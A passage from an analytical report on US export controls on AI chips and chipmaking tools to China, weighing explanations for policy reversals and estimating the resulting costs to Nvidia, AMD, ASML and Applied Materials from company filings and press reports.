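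The access reading predicts this timing, but two other facts weaken the test. The *Journal* also called the rule "long-awaited", so it was not simply a response to Huang's resignation. The scandal also drew attention to the possibility that chips were reaching China through other countries. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed over suspected violations of the controls, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*. Nvidia lost its most influential advocate just as officials gained a stronger reason to act, and either change could have produced the rule.

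### Selling as a way to lead

Huang, Howard Lutnick (the Commerce Secretary, who oversees BIS) and David Sacks (the White House AI adviser in 2025) argued that the controls rested on a confusion between the US lead in AI and one way of protecting it. If they are right, the government's decision to let the H20 back into China was a better strategy for the same goal rather than a retreat.

Huang made the case on an earnings call in May 2025, while the H20 ban was in force. According to The Decoder, he said the policy was "based on the assumption that China cannot make AI chips", and that the assumption was now "clearly wrong". He argued that China would go on developing AI with or without American chips, but that the United States could still influence which chips and accompanying software its developers used. He said that "the platform that wins China is positioned to lead globally."

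The argument depends on how hard it is to switch chips. A team that has written and tuned its software for Nvidia's chips must rework some of it to use Huawei's. As long as most developers stay with Nvidia, they find faults in its system, write tools for it and train new engineers on it, which makes it more attractive to the next developer. A ban forces Chinese developers to do this work for Huawei instead. Huawei can then use the income and experience from a protected home market to compete abroad. Chinese models matter too, because developers in many countries use them. Huang wanted models such as DeepSeek's to run best on American hardware, so that people who adopted them would have a reason to buy American chips.

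Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025) records a similar defense from Sacks on July 15, 2025, the day after Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales. He said the United States was not selling China its "latest and greatest" chips, and that H20 sales would help keep Huawei from gaining a larger share of the world market. But in a Fox Business interview, *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*, he accepted that there were "good arguments for not selling China our leading-edge semiconductors". He objected more strongly to limits on sales outside China, so the interview is a better defense of dropping the AI Diffusion Rule than of selling the H20. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025) quotes him as saying "I consider myself to be a China hawk" on Bloomberg Television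 in October.

Lutnick was blunter when he told CNBC, also on July 15, that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). He described the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. According to his remarks in Quartz, the aim was to stay one step ahead of what China could build so that China would keep buying.

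On this reading, the best chip to sell is slightly better than the Chinese alternative, and the limit should rise as Chinese chips improve. Chinese customers have no reason to buy a chip worse than Huawei's, and a far better one would give them more computing power than is needed to keep them as customers.

The leaders of the House committee on China took up this idea but combined it with a limit on quantity. In a letter to Lutnick on August 25, 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected to basing the threshold on American chips, as "fourth best" does. It proposed two conditions:

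- A chip sold to China should be at most marginally better than the best one China can make in commercially relevant numbers.
- China's total computing power should not exceed 10% of America's.

Suppose China's best mass-produced chip has a TPP of 5,000 and officials define "marginally" as 10%. American companies could then sell chips with a TPP of up to 5,500. If the United States had computing power equal to ten million H100s, China's limit would be one million. If China already had 900,000, American companies could sell it the equivalent of only 100,000 more. The first condition keeps Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, and the second limits how much they can do with it. Lutnick's public remarks included nothing like the second condition, and enough fourth-best chips can do the work of a smaller number of better ones.

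The second part of the argument for selling is that revenue from China paid for the research that kept American companies ahead, as industry had told BIS since 2022. Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion for 2025 if Nvidia could offer competitive products there. But Gordon reports that Nvidia's revenue was 56% higher than a year earlier in a quarter when it shipped no H20s to Chinese customers. For a company growing that fast, influence over developers is a stronger reason to sell than money for research.

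If officials followed this strategy, they would raise the limit when Chinese chips improved, whether or not companies complained or Beijing made threats. They would also have little reason to charge for licenses. A 15% payment makes each sale less profitable, and a government trying to win customers from Huawei would normally want its companies able to cut prices.

Evidence that Chinese customers refused the chips, or bought them while Huawei grew just as quickly, would count against this reading. Some of that evidence soon appeared. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from ordering the H20, and Lutnick's remark about addiction seems to have contributed. Some senior Chinese leaders found it "insulting", according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in OODA Loop's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*. In December 2025, days after Trump said he would allow sales of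 the H200, Sacks himself said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

The research firm Rhodium Group had expected this difficulty. Its *Back to the Future* describes the H20 licenses as an attempt to return to the sliding scale that existed before October 2022, after three years in which the controls had "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Supporters of selling can accept that history and argue that their strategy would have worked if the controls had never given Beijing a reason to replace American chips. But this defends a decision that officials could have made in 2022, and gives little reason to expect Chinese customers to remain dependent on American chips now.

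### Beijing's power to retaliate

The explanations so far focus on Washington and the companies trying to influence it, but other analysts think China limited the controls. Henrietta Levin, writing in Foreign Affairs, argues that China came out of the 2025 trade war "in a position of relative strength". As part of the settlement, the United States agreed not to impose new export controls that specifically targeted Chinese organizations, a trade she calls "unthinkable a year earlier". The concession went well beyond chip sales, because previous administrations had used these controls against Chinese support for Russia's war in Ukraine and human rights abuses in Xinjiang, as well as against military uses of American technology.

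China's power comes from its position in the supply chain. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts American control of "chips" with Chinese control of "rocks". Beijing can cut off raw materials before they reach manufacturers in other countries. In *China's Long Economic War*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu adds that such power works only if a government is willing to accept losses of its own. She notes that China stopped buying American soybeans in May 2025 and restricted more rare earths in October, at some risk to its own economy. She concludes that China is "prepared to absorb pain" but kept its retaliation limited enough to leave room for a deal.

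The events of autumn 2025 fit this account well. On September 29, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Beijing announced new controls on rare earths ten days later, and the two governments then agreed to suspend their measures for a year. The return of the H20 also provides some support. Lutnick said the administration had linked it to a deal on rare earth magnets, according to Newsio's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia's 4th best AI* (2025).

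Unlike the other readings, this one predicts that officials will avoid any measure that would anger Beijing, even one that would cost American companies almost nothing, because they fear retaliation more than lost sales. Adding a single Chinese company to the Entity List usually costs American sellers far less than banning a popular chip. Yet Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by November 2026 the Commerce Department had not added a company to the list in more than a year. Their sources said Lutnick had spent that year "undoing" other officials' efforts to act against Megaspeed because he feared escalating the trade war. Company losses alone would not explain such a broad pause.

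Retaliation has not always worked, however. In December 2024, China banned exports of several minerals to the United States one day after BIS issued its controls on memory and tools. The Biden administration kept those controls and issued the AI Diffusion Rule the following month. Retaliation may work only when it threatens the supply of something as hard to replace as rare earth magnets. If so, the threat should weaken as manufacturers find other suppliers. In *The Burn and the Choke* (2026), Alvin Camba argues that American chip controls will outlast China's rare earth weapon. If he is right, Beijing delayed the controls in 2025 but will not be able to stop them indefinitely.

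Congress could also make Chinese threats less useful by taking away the president's power to lift controls. ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing would then gain less from pressuring the president, and that the MATCH Act would have this effect for controls on chipmaking tools. But China might retaliate anyway, and a president could still enforce the law weakly as a concession.

The new restrictions of November 2026 also test this reading. BIS issued them two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen to meet Xi. China's suspension of its mineral export ban was due to expire later that month, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). A government that feared retaliation above all would probably have waited. Perhaps officials thought the rule was consistent with their promise, because it applied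 to data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore and did not single out Chinese companies.

Xi nevertheless gave Trump an unusually warm welcome. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thought that Beijing blamed the restrictions on divisions within the administration and wanted to preserve its relationship with the president. "Trump is Xi's best option," she said. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips remained open after the meeting. If BIS withdraws the rule in return for minerals, that will be strong evidence that Beijing sets the limit, whereas keeping the rule after China retaliates will be strong evidence that it does not.

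### Questions that separate the readings

Lost sales to China don't measure a company's net loss, because it may sell the same scarce chips to someone else. If net losses were small, the survival of the controls is weak evidence of willingness to pay for AI leadership. Small losses would also weaken the view that officials give way when the cost becomes too high, since Nvidia would have won relief from losses it could easily absorb. The most important figures are those officials had at the time, which may have come from the companies themselves.

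The H20's return is hard to attribute to one cause because Nvidia's lobbying, the magnet negotiations and the public case for selling all coincided in the summer of 2025. Lutnick cited both the magnet deal and the American technology stack to explain the decision, so his statements support two of the readings. Beijing soon told Chinese companies to avoid the H20, which suggests it may not have demanded the chip in exchange for magnets. It may have cared more about the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei needed for its own chips, or about the Entity List. Records of the negotiations could show what China asked for. The H200 needs a separate explanation, because Trump approved its sale in December 2025, after the two governments had suspended their measures.

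**Who had influence?** Accounts of the Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed conflict. Curi and Caputo's sources attribute Lutnick's reluctance to fear of a trade war, but their article also cites a *New York Times* report that his deputy stopped an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had wanted to list the company "for months", and that the decision was Commerce's. The sources say Bessent confronted Lutnick about it, which the Commerce Department denies. Lutnick has agreed to testify with Huang before the Senate Banking Committee on December 10, 2026. On December 3, a Senate panel authorized a subpoena in case he fails to appear (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*).

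**Does withholding chips or selling them protect the lead?** If withholding works, officials gave up some of the lead when they reversed course and let the H20 and H200 into China, and what they received in return indicates how much they valued it. If selling works, they gave up none of the lead, and the reversals don't show how much commercial loss they would accept to keep it. Officials may also have wrongly believed that selling would help, in which case they gave up some of the lead without ever deciding that AI leadership was worth less than the sales.

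## What the controls cost Nvidia and AMD

Most of what the public knows about the cost of the chip controls comes from Nvidia's reports to investors. Companies can face penalties for misleading investors, so these figures are more trustworthy than those in speeches and lobbying letters. But several rest on Nvidia's own guesses about what Chinese customers would have bought. AMD, which sells far fewer AI chips, has reported smaller losses of the same kind.

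### The first warning

On August 26, 2022, six weeks before BIS announced its first chip rules, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the A100 and the forthcoming H100 in China. This put at risk about $400 million of the sales Nvidia had forecast to investors two days earlier, according to the company filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. Nvidia later reported $5.93 billion in revenue for the quarter, so the sales at risk equaled about 7% of the total. AMD received a similar notice, as McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, but did not expect a material loss.

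Nvidia's shares had their steepest one-day fall since March 2020, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). The government then let Nvidia keep transferring the technology it needed to develop the H100, its next product, in China, and allowed exports to support American users of the A100 until March 2023. These permissions did not protect Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers.

The $400 million was closer to an upper limit on the loss than an estimate of it, because customers could buy other products. Nvidia said it was trying to fill Chinese orders with chips that needed no license, and it introduced the A800 in November. Its revenue for the quarter almost exactly matched the roughly $5.9 billion it had forecast before the notice.

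### What "China revenue" counts

Until 2025, Nvidia counted sales billed to China as Chinese revenue. It then began using the location of the customer's headquarters and recalculated the two previous years, as its *Segment Information* explains. The older figures below draw on Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* and, for the 26% share before the controls, PaySpace Magazine's *Nvidia faces ban amidst US-China tech war*. All of them include Hong Kong.

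| Fiscal year ending in January | By billing location ($ billion) | Share of total | By headquarters ($ billion) | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | about 7 | 26% | – | – |
| 2023 | 5.8 | 21% | – | – |
| 2024 | 10.3 | 17% | 12.3 | 20% |
| 2025 | 17.1 | 13% | 25.0 | 19% |
| 2026 | – | – | 19.7 | 9% |

By billing location, sales to China more than doubled under the controls between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025, but China's share of revenue halved because sales elsewhere grew faster. The size of the decline in share also depends on the method used. Between fiscal 2024 and 2025, China's share fell by about four percentage points on one measure and only one point on the other.

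Neither method tracks where the chips went. Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to Singapore in fiscal 2025, although it told investors that products billed there almost always go elsewhere. It also said, as Gordon reported, that American customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data-center computing revenue billed to Singapore in the quarter to July 2025. The headquarters method counts revenue as Chinese when a Chinese computer maker buys Nvidia chips and sells the finished machines in Europe, and as Taiwanese when a Taiwanese server maker buys the chips and sells the servers in China. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-center revenue from Taiwanese companies came from end customers in the United States and Europe, but it does not say where the rest went.

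Both methods also combine AI chips with Nvidia's other products. In fiscal 2026, H20 sales made up at most $4.7 billion of the $19.7 billion in revenue from companies based in China. The remaining $15 billion or more presumably came from gaming chips, networking equipment and other products that the H20 ban did not cover, including some that never entered China. The $19.7 billion figure therefore greatly overstates Nvidia's remaining trade in AI chips with China.

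Quarterly figures show the effect of a rule more clearly. China accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2023, up from 19% a year earlier, according to CapEdge. BIS banned the A800 and H800 that October. In the next quarter, China's share of data-center revenue fell to a "mid-single-digit percentage" (Lim, 2024, *Nvidia's China sales are down to a 'mid-single-digit percentage'*). The H20 then helped bring sales back, so much of the loss from the 2023 rule was temporary.

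### The shock of April 2025

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia (2025) set out the effects in its results for the quarter to April 27:

- It had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter.
- It could not ship another $2.5 billion.
- It took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and for parts it had agreed to buy.
- It forecast revenue of $45.0 billion for the following quarter, after a loss of about $8.0 billion in H20 sales.

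Only the $2.5 billion and the $8.0 billion should be added together, because both are forgone revenue. They total $10.5 billion. The charge is a write-down, and the $4.6 billion is not a loss. Without the ban, Nvidia would have forecast about $53 billion for the following quarter, so it expected to lose about 15% of that quarter's revenue. This estimate is better than most figures for forgone revenue because it covers only a few months ahead. But some Chinese companies may have been stocking up because they expected a ban, in which case Nvidia would have lost some of those sales later anyway.

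The charge lowered Nvidia's adjusted gross margin for the quarter from 71.3% to 61.0%. It reduced adjusted profit by about $3.7 billion after tax, with lower taxes offsetting roughly $0.8 billion of the charge. Nvidia still earned $18.8 billion, 26% more than a year earlier.

### The net loss under two assumptions

The net loss depends on Nvidia's write-downs and on how much of the forgone profit it could recover by selling the same supply to other buyers. Nvidia does not publish a margin for the H20, but at the company's overall margin of 71.3%, $10.5 billion of sales would have brought a gross profit of about $7.5 billion. The table compares two extremes, in which other buyers take either all the H20s and parts at full price or none of them.

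| $ billion, before tax | Supply can be resold | Supply cannot be resold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forgone China profit | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Profit on the same supply sold to other buyers | 7.5 | 0 |
| Write-downs | 0 | 4.5 |
| Net loss | 0 | 12.0 |

The $12.0 billion loss is larger than the forgone revenue because the write-down covered more than two quarters of supply. At a 71.3% margin, the chips for $10.5 billion of sales would have cost $3.0 billion to make. The rest of the charge was for stock and parts meant for later sales. If the H20's margin was lower than the company's average, the forgone profit was smaller. At a 50% margin, the net loss without resale would be about $9.8 billion.

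The write-down is good evidence that Nvidia could not resell most of the stock. Half the H20's price would still have covered the cost of making the chips, so if buyers elsewhere had wanted them at that price, Nvidia would have lost a lot of profit but had little reason to take the charge.

Buyers elsewhere had little use for the H20 because Nvidia designed it primarily for China. It was far slower than the H100, and a data center needs space, power and networking for every chip, however slow. A customer who could buy an H100 or something newer would want a very large discount. One customer outside China bought about $650 million of H20s in the following quarter, so Nvidia (2025) reversed $180 million of the charge, or 4% of it. Those sales reduce the $12.0 billion estimate to about $11.4 billion. A ban on the H200 would leave Nvidia with less unsaleable stock, because it sells that chip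 worldwide.

Nvidia could salvage parts somewhat more easily than finished chips. It first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, and the final charge was lower because it could reuse some materials. But it sometimes has to order more than a year ahead and cannot cancel some of those orders, so a ban that takes effect immediately affects many months of supply.

Nvidia could use factory capacity it had not yet ordered for H20s to make chips for other customers instead. Those chips were in demand. In November 2025 Huang said that "cloud GPUs" (AI chips) "are sold out". The net loss from the ban was therefore probably large in the first two quarters and much smaller afterwards. Multiplying $8 billion by the number of quarters since April 2025 would overstate the loss, because Nvidia could replace most of that revenue.

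### AMD's losses on the MI308

The license requirement of April 2025 also covered the MI308, AMD's weakened chip for China. AMD expected to lose about $1.5 billion in revenue in 2025, equal to 6% of its 2024 revenue of $25.8 billion. It also took a charge of about $800 million.

AMD's losses were much smaller than Nvidia's, but AMD had less profit to absorb them. AMD made an operating loss of $134 million in the quarter when it took its charge, while Nvidia made an operating profit of $21.6 billion in the quarter when it took its own, far larger one. A rule whose cost one company can easily absorb may push a smaller competitor into a loss.

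AMD also recovered more of its write-down. In the last quarter of 2025 it sold about $390 million of MI308s in China and reversed about $360 million, or 45%, of the charge. The difference suggests that a write-down is permanent only if the government keeps the ban or customers lose interest. For a time, AMD had both the American license and the Chinese buyers it needed.

### What the licenses brought back

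Nvidia got much less from the return of the H20. In August 2025, Colette Kress, then its chief financial officer, said H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if geopolitical issues eased. Actual sales were about $50 million. By late February 2026, Nvidia had sold only about $60 million of H20s and no H200s under license, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*.

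Sales of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200, eventually picked up but remained a tiny part of the business. The table leaves out the two quarters between October 2025 and April 2026.

| Quarter ending | Hopper sales to China ($ billion) | Nvidia's total revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|
| April 2025 | 4.6 (H20) | 44.1 |
| July 2025 | 0 | 46.7 |
| October 2025 | about 0.05 | 57.0 |
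| July 2026 | below 0.9 | 96.2 |
| October 2026 | 2.4 | 115.8 |

Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89.0 billion in data-center revenue in the quarter to July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). In the next quarter, they rose to $2.4 billion, about 2% of data-center revenue. Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors in November that Nvidia had stopped these shipments, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), but she did not explain why.

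Nvidia had already stopped forecasting revenue from data-center computing in China. Its February 2026 outlook assumed none, and so did those in August and November. The $2.4 billion was therefore in addition to a forecast of $108 billion.

The Chinese government was the immediate cause of some of the sales lost after August 2025. It discouraged companies from buying the H20 and later restricted imports of the H200, which prevented sales even where the US government allowed them. Critics of the controls reply that American bans gave Beijing the motive to refuse. They may be right, but the lost sales would then be a delayed cost of earlier rules, which is much harder to estimate than the cost of a shipment stopped in April 2025.

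### Testing the $50 billion figure

Huang's $50 billion estimate for China in 2025, the largest figure in the debate, assumed that Nvidia could offer competitive products. The H20 was legal to sell when the year began, but he wanted permission to sell something better. His figure is therefore closer to the combined cost of all the chip controls than to the cost of the H20 ban.

According to Nvidia's figures, without the ban it would have sold about $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025 and about $8.0 billion in the next, a pace of about $30 billion a year. The Bernstein analysts estimated $23 billion for 2025. The H20 would therefore have brought in roughly half of the $50 billion, or somewhat more. The rest depended on removing limits in place since 2022 and 2023.

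It is also unclear whether Huang meant the whole Chinese market or the part that Nvidia could win. In May 2025 he said Nvidia's share of the market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. If $50 billion was the whole market, these shares would give Nvidia between $25 billion and $47.5 billion. Nvidia would reach the higher figure only if Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers lost nearly all their customers once better American chips were available. That is unlikely, because Chinese chips had improved and Beijing wanted companies to buy them. A share of 70% would give Nvidia $35 billion, only $5 billion to $12 billion more than it might have earned from the H20.

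Limited supply is another reason to doubt that Nvidia lost $50 billion in 2025. Huang described the opportunity in August of that year and said three months later that cloud GPUs were sold out. If Nvidia could not make enough chips for its existing customers, many of its sales to China would have replaced sales to someone else. This matters less over several years, because Nvidia can order more capacity if it expects more demand. The $50 billion is therefore more believable as an estimate of what open access to China might be worth in the long run.

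### Losses during a boom

Nvidia's revenue grew so fast that even large losses from the export controls are hard to see in its accounts. Revenue rose 65% in fiscal 2026, to $215.9 billion. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, slightly more than double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Revenue rose $19.6 billion from the previous quarter, nearly twice the $10.5 billion that Nvidia estimated it had forgone in the two quarters after the H20 ban began.

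The ban at first slowed Nvidia's quarter-on-quarter revenue growth, which fell from 12% to 6% in the quarter to July 2025 and then recovered to 22%. But even in the slow quarter, revenue from everything except the H20 rose about 17%, so demand elsewhere was already offsetting the lost H20 sales.

The boom also weakens the argument that Nvidia needs Chinese revenue to pay for research. In the quarter to July 2026, with almost no AI chip sales to China, Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development, 64% more than a year earlier. It also returned about $26 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, so it could have paid for far more research. AMD has less money to spare, so the argument may still apply to it.

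The boom made the cost easy for Nvidia to bear and probably made its complaints easier for officials to dismiss. But it does not explain why officials tightened the controls at some times and eased them at others. When they banned the A800 and H800 in October 2023, Nvidia's revenue had tripled over the previous year. It was growing by 69% a year when they restricted the H20. It was still growing by 56% when they let the H20 back and by 73% when they eased the policy for the H200, so Nvidia could easily have done without the relief.

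A slump would be a harder test of officials' willingness to impose these costs, but the record contains only one weak example. The first controls came when Nvidia was struggling, with flat revenue for fiscal 2023 and a 21% fall in the final quarter (Nvidia, 2023). Officials went ahead, but they put only about $400 million of quarterly sales at risk, and Nvidia soon had a substitute to offer. This shows that they would impose a small cost in bad times, but it is little evidence of whether they would impose a large one.

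Export controls could cost Nvidia much more in the next slump. Nvidia's supply commitments, which are largely promises to buy parts and factory capacity, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If American cloud companies cut their orders, Nvidia would have to pay for supplies it could not use. Suppose Chinese customers wanted $10 billion of chips that had already cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to make. During a boom, Nvidia could sell those chips to someone else and lose almost nothing from a ban. In a slump with no other buyers, the ban would cost it the full $10 billion, made up of $7.5 billion in lost profit and a $2.5 billion write-off.

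A slump would also weaken one of the reasons for restricting sales, which is that chips sold to China leave fewer for American buyers. The ban would cost Nvidia the most when it had a large stock of unsold chips, and officials would then have to defend the ban on security grounds alone.

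## What the controls cost ASML, Applied Materials and other suppliers

The toolmakers expected the October 2022 rules to cost them billions of dollars, but their combined sales to China rose. Nvidia had to redesign its chips each time BIS changed a threshold, but toolmakers could keep selling many of their standard machines to Chinese plants that made older chips. Those plants bought so many that the lost sales to advanced plants are hard to find in the toolmakers' accounts.

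### The warnings of October 2022

On October 12, 2022, within a week of the rules' release, Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, told investors that the controls would cut its revenue for that quarter by about $400 million. In November it warned that it could lose up to $2.5 billion in revenue in fiscal 2023. Lam Research expected to lose $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023, and KLA $600 million to $900 million.

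Applied's revenue for that quarter was $6.75 billion, slightly more than the $6.65 billion it had forecast before the rules. Its revenue rose 3% in fiscal 2023. Lam's revenue in the quarter ending September 2023 was about 31% lower than a year earlier, mainly because memory chipmakers worldwide cut spending. China's share of Lam's revenue rose from 30% to 48% over the same year, so its sales there grew from about $1.5 billion to $1.7 billion.

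These results don't prove the forecasts wrong, because a company can lose sales to some customers while selling more to others. Applied had unfilled orders after a long shortage of parts, so it could send some machines to other buyers. But the forecasts left out how other Chinese customers would react. In *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), the House Select Committee on the CCP found that the five largest toolmakers sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022.

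### The rush for tools still on sale

Some of the new orders were stockpiling, since Chinese chipmakers that expected further bans had good reason to buy machines before they needed them. If a plant that needs ten machines a year buys 16 in 2024, ten in 2025 and four in 2026, the toolmaker's annual sales to it fall by three-quarters over the period, but the toolmaker still sells all 30 machines the plant needed. Measuring the cost of a rule from the peak of a buying rush therefore overstates it.

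At ASML, China's share of sales jumped from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, according to Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). The Dutch license requirement for immersion machines took effect during that third quarter, which suggests that Chinese customers rushed to beat it. But ASML also had a backlog of Chinese orders that it could not fill in earlier years, and it filled many of them when customers elsewhere postponed theirs. China was also building many state-supported plants for older chips, and some of those would have needed tools even without the requirement.

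Some published figures for China's share of ASML's business cover only system sales, meaning machines, while others cover total sales, which include servicing and upgrades. China's share of system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* puts its share of total sales at about 30%. That is more plausible than Caixin's figure of 33% of total sales in 2025, which would mean ASML's service revenue from China had doubled in a year.

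The table uses total sales. The figures for 2022 and 2023 are from ASML's annual reports.

| Year | Total sales (€ billion) | China's share | Sales to China (€ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 21.2 | 14% | 2.9 |
| 2023 | 27.6 | 26% | 7.3 |
| 2024 | 28.3 | 36% | 10.2 |
| 2025 | 32.7 | about 30% | about 9.8 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 44–45 | about 20% | about 8.9 |

In October, for the third quarter in a row, ASML raised its forecast for total sales in 2026, according to *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (金融界, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reported that ASML still expected about 20% of the total to come from China. If so, ASML will sell about three times as much to China in 2026 as it did in 2022.

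### Why China's share of ASML's sales fell

Most of the fall in China's share of ASML's sales comes from growth elsewhere. ASML's sales outside China are on course to rise from €18.1 billion in 2024 to about €35.6 billion in 2026. If sales to China stayed at €10.2 billion, China's share would still fall from 36% to about 22%. The expected decline in sales to China, about €1.3 billion, accounts for only about two of the 16 percentage points.

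New rules and the end of stockpiling both probably contributed to that €1.3 billion, but ASML's accounts don't separate their effects. The company has pointed to demand. In October 2025, ASML (2025) warned that demand from Chinese customers would be significantly lower in 2026 than in the previous two years, when business had been very strong. Three months later, its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, based the 20% forecast on China's share of the order backlog and did not mention a new export rule, according to ASML's transcript.

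ASML's forecasts for China have also been too unreliable to show an effect of this size. In July 2025 the company expected China to provide about 25% of its sales that year, but the actual share was much higher. China's share then rose from 27% in the second quarter to 42% in the third, according to SpaceDaily. In January 2026, ASML (2026) forecast total 2026 sales of €34 billion to €39 billion, which implied Chinese sales of €6.8 billion to €7.8 billion at a 20% share for China. By October the implied figure had risen to about €8.9 billion. In a July interview published by ASML (2026), Dassen attributed the extra demand mainly to Chinese makers of logic chips for the domestic market.

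Even if the rules caused the whole €1.3 billion decline, the damage to ASML would be modest. At its 2025 gross margin of 52.8%, ASML would lose about €0.7 billion of gross profit, compared with the €17.3 billion it made that year. Its net income was €9.6 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it earned €5.0 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*).

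This calculation leaves out the EUV sales ASML might have made in China, because it treats the growth of EUV sales as unrelated to the controls. EUV machines brought in €11.6 billion in 2025, or 48% of ASML's system revenue, up from 38% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese chipmakers could not buy any. ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines that year, at an average of about €240 million each. If Chinese companies would have bought five at that price, ASML lost about €1.2 billion in revenue.

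The ban on selling EUV machines to China now costs ASML little, because it has few machines to spare. ASML expected to ship about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, and by July it had nearly all the orders it needed for 2027, even with 30% more capacity. Selling a machine to China would have meant a longer wait for a customer in Taiwan or South Korea. The ban would have cost ASML more in years when it had trouble filling its order book. ASML also plans to make 30% more immersion DUV machines in 2027, and tighter limits on selling those to China would hurt it more if the AI boom ended after it had expanded.

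### Applied Materials and the Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule of September 29, 2025 offers a better measure of what a single tool restriction costs, because Applied Materials published an estimate within days. The rule stopped the company from sending some products, parts and services to particular Chinese customers without a license. Its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025) put the loss at about $110 million for the quarter ending in October and $600 million for fiscal 2026.

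Applied expected to lose about 2% of a year's sales, based on its fiscal 2025 revenue of $28.4 billion. BIS issued the rule with four weeks left in the quarter. At the pace of those four weeks, the loss over a full year would have been about $1.4 billion. Applied's estimate for the year may have been lower because it expected to win some licenses, or because some large shipments had been due in October.

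A few weeks later the company cut about 4% of its workforce. S and Chakravarty, reporting for Reuters, linked the cuts to both export restrictions and a plan to streamline operations. The Affiliates Rule is unlikely to be the only reason, since the company was growing and the rule affected only 2% of its sales. ASML announced cuts of about the same proportion, mainly among managers and IT staff, in January 2026, on the day it reported record annual sales. Companies also reorganize in good years, so layoffs are poor evidence of what a rule cost them.

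Applied did not lose the sales it had expected to lose in fiscal 2026, because the US suspended the rule in November 2025 as part of its truce with China. Applied's executives said the suspension would restore about $600 million of sales. The company may have lost some revenue in October, but it may have recovered part of that by delivering orders late.

Applied Materials' revenue for the quarter to October 2026 rose 53% to $10.41 billion, and its profit rose from $1.90 billion to $2.72 billion, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). Adding the nine months reported in the company's *Form 10-Q* (2026) brings revenue for the fiscal year to $34.4 billion, up 21%. The increase of about $6 billion was ten times the original estimate of the sales threatened by the Affiliates Rule.

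Applied's net income for the year was about $10.1 billion, but this overstates how well the business did, because Applied gained $927 million on its shareholdings in other companies in the first nine months. Operating income rose 13% over those months. Spending on research, development and engineering rose 15%, to $3.1 billion, so the smaller share of revenue from China did not lead to an overall cut in research. Applied might have spent more if it had had more Chinese customers, but its accounts can't show whether it would have.

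The largest direct payment came in February 2026, when Applied Materials agreed to pay the Commerce Department $252.5 million over shipments to China between November 2020 and July 2022 (Applied Materials, 2026). BIS alleged that the shipments broke export rules, and the company attributed them to a misunderstanding of how the rules applied. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action.

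The shipments all took place before the October 2022 controls, so the settlement is not a cost of those controls. It also differs from forgone revenue, because a company that follows the rules avoids penalties but still loses the sales they forbid. The case may still make the current controls more expensive, because a penalty of this size gives toolmakers more reason to turn down orders that would be legal when they are unsure who the customer is.

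### Competing under different rules

The main complaint of Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, in November 2025 was that looser rules let foreign rivals keep selling to Chinese companies that Applied could not serve. He estimated that restrictions had closed about 10% of the Chinese market to Applied in fiscal 2024 and more than twice as much in fiscal 2025, according to TrendForce's *Applied Materials Flags a 2026 China Fab Spending Drop* (2025).

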